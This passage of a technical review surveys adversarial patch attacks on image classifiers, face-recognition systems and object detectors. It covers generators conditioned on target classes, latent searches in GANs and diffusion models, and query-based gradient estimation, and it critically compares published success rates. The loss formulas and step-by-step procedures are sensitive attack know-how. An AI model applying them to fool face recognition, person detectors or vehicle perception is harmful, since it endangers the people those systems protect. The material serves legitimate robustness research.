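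This rule may not guarantee the correct label. An attacker might get exactly six of the other masked images classified as "toaster" and leave the rest correct, and the rule would then seem to return "toaster". The paper's four theorems concern how often the masks cover a patch and don't rule out this attack. The 75.5% figure is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older one-round defence that guarantees only a warning.

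Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which warns when an answer changes under a mask or has low confidence. For 2% patches on ImageNet, the paper reports a gap of 0.1 points between ordinary and certified accuracy, compared with 9.1 for the previous best method. However, an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over.

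PatchCleanser's certificate also requires a clean image with a known label, so it describes performance on a test set, not the safety of a new camera image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing defences of this kind can never certify an image once a patch has changed the underlying classifier's answer. Its own defence uses combinations of up to four masks to certify such images. On ImageNet with 16-by-16-pixel patches, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images whose patches had fooled the classifier, compared with none for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The extra masks lower the certified rate on clean images, where MRCert certified 39.5% against 32-pixel patches and PatchCURE certified 53.4%.

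## Generators conditioned on the target class and trained only on a surrogate

The generators in this section alter the whole image slightly, usually by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, so their success rates don't apply to patches. They are still the best available evidence of how well targeted attacks transfer when a generator learns only from a surrogate, because most of them never use the victim model during training. PS-GAN, Vax-a-Net and G-Patch, which do produce patches, learned from the gradients of the model they attacked.

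### AdvGAN's distilled surrogates

AdvGAN, from 2018, is one of the earliest of these systems. It adds its generator's output G(x) to the photograph x. Each target needs its own generator, but a trained G altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, while direct optimisation took Xiao and colleagues more than three hours.

AdvGAN's static distillation trains a surrogate f to copy the outputs of a victim b:

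min_f  E[ H(f(x), b(x)) ]

H is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities, and the images x come from outside b's training data. The weakness is that f may disagree with b on the strange images that G produces. Dynamic distillation therefore adds those images to the surrogate's objective:

min_f  E[ H(f(x), b(x)) ] + E[ H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))) ]

The extra queries help more against some victim networks than others. On handwritten digits, they raised the attack's success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% against one network and from 87.3% to 94.0% against another.

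Xiao and colleagues also report "92.76% accuracy" in a public challenge to attack an adversarially trained digit classifier. This is probably the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the semi-white-box figure was lower, at 88.93%. If so, the winning black-box attack fooled the classifier on only about 7% of the images.

The class-conditional system in Moraffah and Liu's *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) also uses the victim's outputs, so it is not transfer-only either. Its generator takes noise and a class label and learns to produce images near the victim's class boundaries, using a surrogate that imitates the victim's outputs.

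### Matching photographs of the target

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, TTP, without any information from the victim model. They argue that ordinary targeted losses rely on the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from model to model. TTP instead learns to alter images so that the surrogate responds to them as it does to real photographs of the target class.

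Let p be the surrogate's list of probabilities for an altered image and q its list for a photograph of the target class. The main loss is

L = E[ Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j) + Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j) ]

Suppose there are only three classes, "fire truck", "ambulance" and "toaster". The surrogate gives an image of a real fire truck probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and an altered image 80%, 2% and 18%. The cross-entropy for "fire truck" is 0.22 for both images, but L is 0.43. L reaches zero only when the altered image gets the same probabilities as the real one for all three classes.

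The objective has two more terms. The first applies the same loss to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. The second compares similarities within a batch, so that the altered images resemble their altered copies about as much as photographs of the target resemble each other.

Each generator needs about 1,300 photographs of its target class and 50,000 other images, which can be paintings. The surrogate can be a network that learned image features without labels, rather than a classifier. With such a surrogate, TTP still beat two earlier generators, GAP and CDA, whose surrogate was trained with labels.

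The table gives targeted success at a limit of 16 levels, averaged over ten targets and four unseen models for each surrogate. Po-TRIP is an iterative attack that optimises every image separately:

| Attack | From VGG19 | From DenseNet-121 | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po-TRIP | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| GAP | 11% | 40% | 64% |
| CDA | 12% | 47% | 69% |
| TTP | 38% | 60% | 80% |

GAP uses plain cross-entropy and still reaches 64% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so distribution matching accounts for only a small part of the lead over Po-TRIP in that case. It matters much more with VGG19, where TTP's rate is three times that of the other generators.

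TTP still averaged 74% with 100 targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the ten targets don't seem to have been unusually easy. Adversarially trained models were harder to attack. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on four ResNets together and attacked a ResNet-50 that had received light adversarial training. The generators reached the target in 14.2% of cases at 16 levels and 70.2% at 32. Against a version trained on attacks twice as strong, the rates were 1.2% and 34.2%.

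TTP has no class input, because the photographs determine the target. An attacker who wants 100 targets has to train 100 generators.

### One network for many targets

Yang, Dong and colleagues, in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, presented at the ECCV conference in 2022, gave the generator the target class as an input. It works as follows:

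1. A small mapping network W turns the one-hot vector of the target class, 1_c, into a list of numbers called a class embedding.
2. An encoder turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps.
3. The generator copies the embedding to every position and adds it to the stack, so that information about the target is available everywhere in the image.
4. A decoder turns the stack into raw values v, and the final change is ε tanh(v), which always stays between -ε and ε.

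With F as the surrogate, whose weights never change, the objective is

min  E_{x,c} [ CE( F(x + G(x, W(1_c))), c ) ]

Each training batch uses new photographs and random target classes. The loss is close to the one Vax-a-Net uses for its patch generator, but F is a surrogate and G also receives the image. No discriminator compares the results with real images, so the system is a conditional generator but not a GAN in the usual sense.

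A single network's success rate declined as Yang and colleagues increased its number of targets from 10 to 200, so they covered ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 20 networks of 50 targets each. Similar targets in one network also interfered with each other. To separate similar targets, the researchers represented each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer, then sampled each group with a probability proportional to the determinant of the group's similarity matrix. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 - s². It is 0.99 when s is 0.1 and 0.19 when s is 0.9, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be grouped together.

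These are targeted success rates at a limit of 16 levels, averaged over six unseen models:

| Test | Surrogate | Best iterative attack | CDA, one network per target | Conditional generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 targets | Inception v3 | 3.5% | 45.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 targets | ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| 1,000 targets | Inception v3 | 2.5% | Not tested | 29.1% |

In the eight-target tests, one conditional network outperformed eight CDA networks, so sharing a network among a few targets need not reduce transfer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class input, because the two systems also limit and smooth their image changes differently. In the 1,000-target test, success was highest on two models related to the surrogate, Inception v4 (35.9%) and Inception-ResNet v2 (37.4%), and averaged 25.3% on the other four victim models.

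The generator still failed on some pairs of models. With "sea lion" as the only target and a limit of 10 levels, it succeeded in 29.8% of cases when trained on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, but in only 0.14% when the two were swapped.

Yang and colleagues also tested the changes without the photographs, stretching each one to the full brightness range and giving it to classifiers as an image. Three classifiers that had supplied no gradients assigned the target class an average probability of 35% to 46%, compared with less than 1% for changes made by MIM, a ten-step iterative attack. Apparently, the generator had learned to draw patterns that several models classify as the target, while MIM had produced patterns closer to noise.

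### The case for plain iterative attacks

The low scores for iterative attacks may partly reflect how researchers ran them. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that most tests stopped after too few steps to reach the best targeted transfer. They posted the paper before either TTP or the conditional generator appeared, so it criticises the existing practice and does not answer those two systems. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they found that even a basic iterative attack transfers well if it runs for long enough with simple additions. They improved it further by replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss:

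L = -Z_t

Z_t is the surrogate's raw score for the target. The gradients of the two losses show the difference:

∇CE = -(1 - P_t) ( ∇Z_t - Σ_{i≠t} r_i ∇Z_i )

∇L = -∇Z_t

P_t is the target's probability, and r_i is class i's share of the remaining probability. Once the surrogate gives the target 99%, the factor 1 - P_t shrinks the cross-entropy gradient to a hundredth of its full size, even though the victim may need a much larger change. The logit loss lacks this factor. However, many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a factor shared by all entries has no effect. The two gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy also lowers the competing scores, while the logit loss only raises the target's.

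*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested the logit attack on all twelve pairings of four convolutional networks. Average targeted success rose from 8.4% after 20 steps to 19.5% after 100 and 22.4% after 300. Success after 300 steps ranged from 1.3% to 71.8% depending on the pair, so the choice of models can matter more than the number of steps.

The two sides disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Zhao and colleagues want iterative attacks to run until they stop improving, and object that rival methods need extra data and a newly trained model for each target. Naseer and colleagues used the same surrogate and perturbation limit for every attack and ran the rival attacks with their published default settings, but their main comparison doesn't include the logit attack. Yang and colleagues also used each rival's recommended settings, and they compared the time per image. Excluding training,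 their generator took about 15 milliseconds per image, while the logit attack took 3.9 seconds.

Yang and colleagues ran the logit attack for 300 steps, but it averaged only 2.0% success in the 1,000-target test, compared with 29.1% for the conditional generator. Too few steps therefore can't explain the gap, but the choice of surrogate might explain some of it. That test used only Inception v3 as the surrogate, and in the eight-target tests the logit attack succeeded almost three times as often with ResNet-152 (8.9%) as with Inception v3 (3.2%). Even with ResNet-152, the conditional generator succeeded more than five times as often as the logit attack.

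### Replacing the class label with a sentence

In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (ECCV 2024), Fang, Kong and colleagues think one-hot vectors give the generator too little information about the target class. A one-hot vector identifies the class but doesn't describe what it looks like or which other classes resemble it. The generator has to learn this from the surrogate, which they argue ties it to the surrogate's decision boundaries.

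Their generator, CGNC, uses a text description instead. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and its text encoder turns the phrase "a photo of a sea lion" into 512 numbers. A small network condenses these to 16, which CGNC adds to the image features at several stages of the encoder. The decoder receives the full 512 numbers through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

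Q comes from the image features, and K and V come from the text. Cross-attention normally lets each part of an image draw on different words, but here CLIP supplies only one vector per phrase. If each image attends only to its own phrase, the softmax has a single entry, which always equals 1, so every position receives the same V. The layer would then be another way of feeding in the class, without selecting anything from the text.

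With the same eight targets and limit of 16 levels, CGNC averaged 52.8% over six unseen models with Inception v3 as the surrogate and 58.4% with ResNet-152. Fang and colleagues report 42.7% and 40.5% for Yang and colleagues' generator, well below the 51.1% and 47.0% that Yang and colleagues reported. Nearly all of the difference comes from two victim models, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of them.

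A safer comparison uses only the three victim models that have the same name and the same published rate for the older generator in both papers. On these, CGNC reaches 48.8% against the older generator's 42.2% when trained on Inception v3, and 59.7% against 41.8% when trained on ResNet-152. The abstract reports an improvement of 21.46 points on DenseNet-121, but the older figure appears to be for DenseNet-201, where the improvement is 18.5 points.

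Fang and colleagues tested how much each component contributed, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. These are averages over VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet-201, with the older generator's published results added:

| Generator | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' generator | 47.4% |
| CGNC with one-hot labels, without cross-attention | 57.4% |
| CGNC with CLIP text, without cross-attention | 59.2% |
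| Full CGNC | 65.4% |

Replacing one-hot labels with text added less than 2 points. More than half of the total improvement was already present with one-hot labels, so it must come from other changes, such as using altered copies of the training images. Cross-attention added about 6 points, but Fang and colleagues did not test it with one-hot labels, so some of that gain may not depend on the text either. The evidence that one-hot conditions are too poor is therefore weak.

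CGNC works better than the older design when one network has many targets. With 200 targets and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it scored 14.7 points higher. Fang and colleagues estimate that five CGNC networks could cover all 1,000 classes about as well as 20 of the older ones.

An attacker who cares about a single target can also train CGNC for five more epochs on that class alone. Plain fine-tuning lowered the success rate for some targets because the changes relied too heavily on particular regions of the image. Fang and colleagues fixed this by randomly blanking out blocks that made up 20% of each change during training. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the fine-tuned networks averaged 70.0% success over the six victims, compared with 52.8% for DGTA-PI, an earlier method with one generator per target. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the averages were 68.8% and 65.4%.

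### Iterative attacks catch up

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on newer models, with a limit of 16 levels and 300 steps for the iterative attacks. It covers TTP and two later generators but neither Yang and colleagues' generator nor CGNC. M3D trains its generator against two models at once and also reduces the disagreement between them. AIM gives its generator an example picture of the target. The table shows average targeted success on undefended models other than ResNet-50, the review's default surrogate:

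| Attack | Type | Three convolutional networks | Four transformer-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Iterative | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| M3D | Generator | 76.0% | 51.3% |
| Everywhere | Iterative | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| CFM | Iterative | 54.7% | 42.4% |
| TTP | Generator | 52.3% | 24.7% |
| AIM | Generator | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Logit | Iterative | 19.6% | 10.8% |

The best iterative attack, L2T, now beats the best generator in the review, particularly on transformers. Generators are still faster, but they evidently have no general advantage in targeted transfer. L2T succeeds because of the image transformations it learns during the attack, so this result is stronger evidence for improved iterative attacks than for simple ones.

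The review's figures show why comparisons across categories can mislead. TTP reached its target on ResNet-50 in 71.1% of cases, slightly less than on VGG-16 (71.8%), while Naseer and colleagues had measured 97.0% on a ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients. M3D also did slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. The review doesn't specify the generators' surrogate, so they may have learned from an older version of ResNet-50 or from another model. Similarly, the logit attack succeeded on ResNet-50 itself in only 57.2% of cases, so its poor transfer here is not good evidence against Zhao and colleagues.

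None of the three generators did well against strong defences. Their success rate was at most 0.2% against the adversarially trained model and at most 1.7% against DiffPure.

### Which findings should apply to patches

These comparisons don't include patches, so their relevance has to be inferred. The training method should carry over with few changes, since an attacker could train Vax-a-Net's patch generator on a surrogate and give it a class embedding instead of a one-hot vector. But the generators that produced the transfer rates above could all adapt their changes to each photograph, an advantage that a reusable sticker would lose.

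Yang and colleagues' test with stretched changes is the most encouraging result for patches. Unseen classifiers recognised the target in changes stretched to the full brightness range, which a patch can also use. But each pattern filled the entire image, with no real object present. A patch covering 5% of a photograph has to outweigh everything else in it, and the pattern may not work when shrunk to that size.

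Grouping dissimilar targets should also help a patch generator, since the interference seems to come from sharing a network. CLIP descriptions are harder to judge because they added so little on their own, even for whole-image changes.

The number of steps and the choice of loss also matter when optimising a patch directly. ImageNet-Patch used 5,000 rounds, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain its 4% targeted success on unseen models. It used cross-entropy, and a logit loss might have done better. But Karmon and colleagues used logits for LaVAN, and their small patches worked only on the network that supplied the gradients.

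Success is hardest to predict against adversarially trained victims. The ImageNet-Patch patches reached their target on such models in at most 0.5% of cases, but they were optimised directly on three older surrogates, and it is unclear whether a generator trained on better ones would do better. TTP's success on adversarially trained models rose steeply when its limit on pixel changes doubled from 16 to 32 levels, which might suggest that patches, which have no such limit, would do well.

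## Searching inside a pretrained GAN, with surrogate gradients or with queries

Instead of training a generator, an attacker can download a GAN pretrained on ordinary pictures, keep its weights fixed, and search for an input that makes it output an adversarial patch. This input is the latent vector z, which is normally drawn at random, and the latent space is the set of all possible values of z.

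Training a generator and searching a latent space minimise the same loss over different variables:

Training:  min_W  E_{z,x} [ L( A(G_W(z), x), t ) ]

Latent search:  min_z  E_x [ L( A(G_W(z), x), t ) ]

W stands for the generator's weights, A pastes the patch onto the image x, and L is a model's loss for the target t. Training produces a network that can output many patches, while a search produces one patch and must be repeated for each new target.

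An attacker who has a model's gradients can backpropagate them through the frozen GAN to z, just as they are backpropagated to the weights when a generator is trained. A BigGAN trained on ImageNet can output a patch with 49,152 colour values from a z with 120 entries, so at any point the search can change the patch in at most 120 independent directions. The attack is transfer-only if the gradients come from a surrogate and white-box if they come from the victim.

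The pictures look natural only when z is near the values used to train the GAN, which cluster around zero. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) therefore clips every entry of z to a range from -τ to τ. A larger τ makes the attack stronger but the picture less natural.

### Face patches that transfer

The best evidence that latent search helps transfer comes from face recognition. Xiao, Gao and colleagues, in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), a different team from AdvGAN's, tested patches shaped like the frame of a pair of glasses. A face-recognition model f turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two faces by their distance:

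D(x, x_t) = ‖ f(x) - f(x_t) ‖²

The model accepts two photographs as the same person if they are similar enough. An attacker who wants to impersonate the person in x_t minimises the distance D, so impersonation is equivalent to a targeted attack. In a dodging attack, the attacker maximises the distance from their own photograph.

GenAP uses a surrogate model's gradients to search the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on faces, and makes a separate patch for each pair of attacker and target. The impersonation rates are over 400 pairs of celebrity photographs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

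| Patch | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same region copied from the target's photo | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the target's face | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| GenAP | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

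The second row shows severe overfitting to the surrogate. The optimised pixels always fooled ArcFace, but on all four unseen systems they did slightly worse than copying the target's features. Starting the pixel search from the target's face instead of the attacker's helped. Both searches could change each pixel by at most 40 of the 255 brightness levels, so the one that started from the attacker's face could not have reached all the same patches. When Xiao and colleagues raised the limit, though, success on unseen models peaked at about 40 levels and then fell. An attacker relying on a surrogate may therefore do better to limit pixel changes, even though a patch attack doesn't require it.

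GenAP narrows but does not close the gap between surrogate and victim, and its advantage depends on the surrogate. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP reached 27.5% on ArcFace and 24.5% on CosFace, below both the pixels that started from the target's face (30.0% and 33.0%) and the simple copy (47.3% and 37.0%).

One could suppose that any restriction on the patch would reduce overfitting. Xiao and colleagues tested this by repeating the search in StyleGAN2 networks with other weights:

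| StyleGAN2 weights | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Trained on faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

The car network has the same design and number of latent values as the face network. Its patches still fooled the surrogate but transferred far worse than optimised pixels. The benefit therefore seems to come from face-like features, which different face-recognition models all learn to use, rather than from having fewer variables.

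The latent space also has to be large enough. When the search could change only StyleGAN2's ordinary input, it fooled the surrogate in 41.8% of cases. The results above come from searching a larger space, made up of a separate vector for each layer and the network's noise inputs.

The dodging results look even better. With ArcFace as the surrogate, GenAP dodged Face++ in 79.8% of cases, compared with 16.3% for optimised pixels. But GenAP's patch covers the attacker's eyes with parts of another face, which might prevent a match even if the patch weren't optimised. The comparison doesn't include an unoptimised generated face as a control.

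In a physical test, one volunteer wore printed frames for three targets. A version of GenAP brought him closer to the target than the pixel patches did in five of six combinations of target and unseen model. Xiao and colleagues report only similarity scores for this test, so it is unclear how often a system would have accepted him.

### Classifiers and object detectors

A search can also change values deeper inside the GAN. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) altered the outputs of BigGAN's internal layers and made small changes to its input. Their patches covered a sixteenth of an ImageNet photograph and had to work on any photograph, in any position. In most experiments, the researchers used the gradients of the victim, a ResNet50.

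They wanted patches that would help people understand the classifier. One patch that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a picture of a traffic light onto a photo of a bee. The classifier's answer changed from "bee" at 55% confidence to "fly" at 97%. To make a patch resemble something other than its target class, they added loss terms from BigGAN's discriminator and from a second classifier.

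Casper and colleagues also optimised pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done, using the same transformations and smoothness penalty and starting from a BigGAN image. This was the least effective of the seven methods they compared, but the comparison may be unfair to it because they kept only patches that the classifier did not label as the target when the patches were presented alone. This rule probably removed some of the strongest patches, and it removed more from the pixel method than from most of the others.

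Their test on an unseen model was less successful. They trained 64 patches on an ensemble that included two adversarially trained ResNet50s and tested them on an ordinary ResNet50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" gave the target class an average probability above 10%, which is often too low to make it the top prediction. The victim shared its architecture with two of the surrogates, so a victim with a different architecture would probably be harder to fool.

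For object detectors, latent search transferred worse than optimised pixels. Hu and colleagues used BigGAN to make pictures of dogs that hide the person wearing them. They measured average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms. It is 100% without a patch in their tests, and lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
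| Plain grey square | 72.7% | 74.2% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| BigGAN patch trained on YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 43.5% | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| Earlier pixel patch trained on a YOLO detector | 2.1% | 22.5% | 12.9% | 39.4% |

This is consistent with the results on faces. A dog picture looks natural, but it has about as little to do with detecting people as a car picture has to do with recognizing faces. Against Faster R-CNN, the BigGAN patch was only 9 points better than a grey square.

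The small latent space may also make it harder to find a patch that works under many conditions. When Hu and colleagues tested patches under all their transformations together, training the patches with those transformations lowered the detector's average precision only from 63.4% to 60.4%. On a real shirt worn about two metres from the camera, a patch trained through the victim detector lowered the share of detections from 100% to between 24% and 44%.

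### Searching with the victim's outputs

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper searched BigGAN without any gradients from the detector. They added random noise to z, submitted the resulting patches and used the detector's scores to estimate a gradient:

ĝ = (1 / nσ) Σ_i L(z + σ ε_i) ε_i

Each ε_i is a random vector, σ sets the size of the noise, and n is the number of candidates per step. Suppose z is a single number, currently 0, and the loss is 3z. If σ is 0.1 and the two noise values are 1 and -1, the losses are 0.3 and -0.3, so ĝ is (0.3 + 0.3) / 0.2 = 3, the correct slope. With many dimensions and few candidates, the estimate is much noisier.

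A calculation shows how much the GAN helps. If the loss changes linearly and its constant part adds no noise, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

√( n / (n + d + 1) )

where d is the number of variables. Lapid and colleagues used up to 110 candidates per step. In a latent space of 120 dimensions, the size they list for their experiments (elsewhere they give 128), the cosine is about 0.69. For a patch of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, it is about 0.02, similar to what Liu and colleagues measured in 2016 between the gradients of different ImageNet classifiers. With so few queries per step, a search over pixels thus learns little more about the victim's gradient than a surrogate would reveal for free.

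The measured results fit this. These are average precisions for detecting people, with the best setting of each attack:

| Attack | Access to the victim | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | 93.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Patch of Invisibility | Outputs | 16.3% | 28.6% | 57.3% |
| Similar gradient estimate, on pixels | Outputs | 77.9% | 71.8% | 87.7% |
| Random search in BigGAN | Outputs | 67.1% | 53.5% | 87.0% |
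| Hu and colleagues | Gradients | 14.5% | 36.1% | 86.6% |
| Pixel patch | Gradients | 11.3% | 25.6% | 85.9% |

Searching BigGAN at random achieved much less, so the estimated gradient matters as well as the smaller search space. On L-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the query attack beat both attacks that had the real gradients by almost 30 points, but those attacks ran with their default settings, which probably suited L-DETR badly. Under the query attack, Tiny-YOLOv4's average precision ranged from 16.3% to 33.3% across eight settings.

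The patches had some effect on detectors that the search had not queried. The best patch for Tiny-YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv5s to 36.0%, but L-DETR only to 77.7%.

Lapid and colleagues allowed 110,000 queries per patch, with 110 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. Their formula averages each candidate's loss over a set of photographs, so the detector may have processed many more than 110,000 images. They acknowledge that the attacker also needs the detector's confidence scores. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested on the road in 2024 showed the driver only the recognised sign, which would give this method very little information to guide its search.

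### Pixel searches, and a surrogate as a starting point

*BB-Patch* also estimates gradients from queries, but for the patch's pixels. At each step, Kumar, Gupta and Buduru compare the model's loss with and without a small random change to the patch. On ImageNet, their patches lowered three classifiers' accuracy from 64–68% to 34–36%. They don't state how many queries this took.

Their transfer results are hard to believe. The patch trained on ResNet50 reduced accuracy to 34.21% on ResNet50, 34.21% on MobileNet and 34.22% on VGG16. Accuracies rarely match so closely across different networks, so the table may contain an error. Occlusion could explain part of the drop, but the tests include no random patch as a control. Even taken at face value, the results show no transfer advantage from using queries. On unseen ImageNet models, their patches left an average accuracy of 35.2%, compared with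 34.7% for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method and a surrogate's gradients.

An attacker can save queries by starting from a surrogate. Dutta and Zhang adapted IAP, their nearly invisible patch, in this way:

1. Choose the patch's position with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 surrogate.
2. Optimise the pixels for 400 steps with the surrogate's gradients.
3. Refine them for 200 steps with gradients estimated from the victim's outputs, using at most 12,000 queries, or 60 per step.

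On 500 ImageNet photographs per victim model, the untargeted success rate was 89% on EfficientNet and between 94% and 97% on MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, VGG13 and DenseNet121. The patches covered 14% of the image but closely resembled what they covered, so occlusion probably does not explain the result. The success rates are much higher than those of the transfer-only patches above, but they are for untargeted attacks, whereas IAP's white-box rates of 99% were for a chosen class.

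The query limit applies to each image, so attacking ten images could take 120,000 queries. That is more than Patch of Invisibility's stated budget for an entire patch, which works on many photographs. Querying the victim model lets the attacker correct a surrogate's mistakes, but the number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the patch can be reused.

More recent work focuses on limiting the number of queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a generator-free search that learns which positions are promising, estimates gradients for the pixels there and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

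### Diffusion models in place of the GAN

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little at each step. An attacker can leave its weights unchanged, as with a GAN, and alter the intermediate values between steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several attacks of this kind on object detectors. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera images. It starts from a harmless seed patch and steers each denoising step in a direction that is either computed from the victim's gradients (white-box) or estimated from the robot actions the victim outputs (query-based).

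For faces, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, built a query-based impersonation attack on Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator. They convert photographs of the attacker and the target into latent values, x_a and x_t, and mix them to get the starting patch:

p_0 = (1 - α) x_a + α x_t

In each round, the method removes some noise, pushes the patch away from the attacker's features and towards the target's, and pastes the decoded result onto the attacker's face. It then queries the victim and adjusts the patch to bring the victim's output closer to its output for the target. The diffusion model supplies part of the direction, which is meant to save queries.

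Wang and colleagues tested SAP-DIFF on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet with two sets of photographs. They report that it raised the success rate by 45.66% on average over the best earlier method and needed about 40% fewer queries. The 45.66% could be in percentage points or a relative increase, and the two are very different if the earlier rate was low.

Some of this success may come from the starting patch, which already contains the target's face. In GenAP's tests, copying part of the target's face without any optimisation fooled ArcFace in 47.3% of cases. SAP-DIFF also needs the full list of numbers that the victim model computes for each face. Face++ and Aliyun returned only a similarity score for each pair of photographs, so an attacker could not use SAP-DIFF in this form on them.

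## The 2025 context-aware conditional GAN and its black-box claim

The attacks in the previous section are guided by either a surrogate's gradients or the victim's outputs. It is hard to tell which model Kazoom and colleagues used to train their patches. They posted a preprint in September 2025 and published a version in March 2026 at a workshop of WACV, a computer-vision conference. In both abstracts, they describe a conditional GAN that makes realistic, targeted patches for black-box victims, with success rates "consistently exceeding 99%".

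This result would be extraordinary if the generator never used the victim model, since the ten patches in ImageNet-Patch averaged only 4% targeted success on unseen models.

### The training procedure

The preprint's algorithm takes a set of photographs, a seed patch s and a target class t, and repeats these steps for each photograph x:

1. Run x through a surrogate ResNet-50 and compute a Grad-CAM map for the target class.
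2. Centre the mask on the map's peak.
3. Run the seed patch through the generator G, a U-Net, to get G(s).
4. Paste G(s) onto x, which gives the patched image x'.
5. Compute the loss and update the weights of G.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + λ₁ L_patch + λ₂ L_perc

L_adv = -log P(t | x')

L_patch = ‖G(s) - s‖²

L_perc = ‖φ(G(s)) - φ(s)‖²

L_adv rewards classification as the target class. L_patch compares the new patch with the seed pixel by pixel, and L_perc compares their features φ in a VGG16 network with fixed weights. Shifting a striped texture by one pixel would raise L_patch a lot but L_perc only a little, so L_perc penalizes small changes only lightly if they leave the overall pattern intact. Kazoom and colleagues don't give values for λ₁ and λ₂, which is an important omission because PS-GAN's results depended heavily on how strictly it enforced resemblance.

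The Grad-CAM map is computed for the target class, which usually isn't in the photograph. If the target is "theatre" and the photograph shows a car, for example, the map peaks where the ResNet-50's features most strongly support "theatre". If no region supports the target, setting negative values to zero leaves a map of all zeros, and the peak is arbitrary. For a 224-pixel image, the map is a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the smaller of the two patches in the main tests.

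Other attacks had already optimised the patch's position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) lists earlier ones that optimised position and texture together, by gradient descent or reinforcement learning. Choosing the position with Grad-CAM takes less computation and doesn't use the victim model.

### Results by model, size and placement

Kazoom and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers with patches covering 2% and 8% of the image. Each cell gives what they call the attack success rate, followed by what they call target-class success, in per cent:

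| Model | Patch | Centre | Random position | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 32 px | 91.51 / 90.46 | 29.46 / 29.41 | 99.71 / 99.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 32 px | 4.75 / 0.00 | 4.98 / 2.21 | 97.75 / 93.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 32 px | 96.74 / 95.73 | 2.66 / 0.53 | 98.38 / 89.32 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 px | 98.01 / 79.38 | 22.26 / 7.56 | 33.39 / 28.67 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32 px | 65.88 / 65.66 | 22.26 / 7.56 | 95.35 / 94.09 |
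| Swin-B/16 | 32 px | 67.78 / 59.77 | 6.71 / 6.35 | 99.30 / 99.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | 64 px | 79.67 / 65.59 | 14.62 / 9.13 | 99.59 / 99.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 64 px | 50.52 / 39.49 | 8.73 / 5.63 | 99.98 / 99.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 px | 79.89 / 53.88 | 87.91 / 57.91 | 99.99 / 99.98 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 px | 83.91 / 67.39 | 27.64 / 24.39 | 99.93 / 99.93 |
| ViT-L/16 | 64 px | 67.92 / 62.70 | 44.21 / 29.06 | 99.89 / 99.88 |
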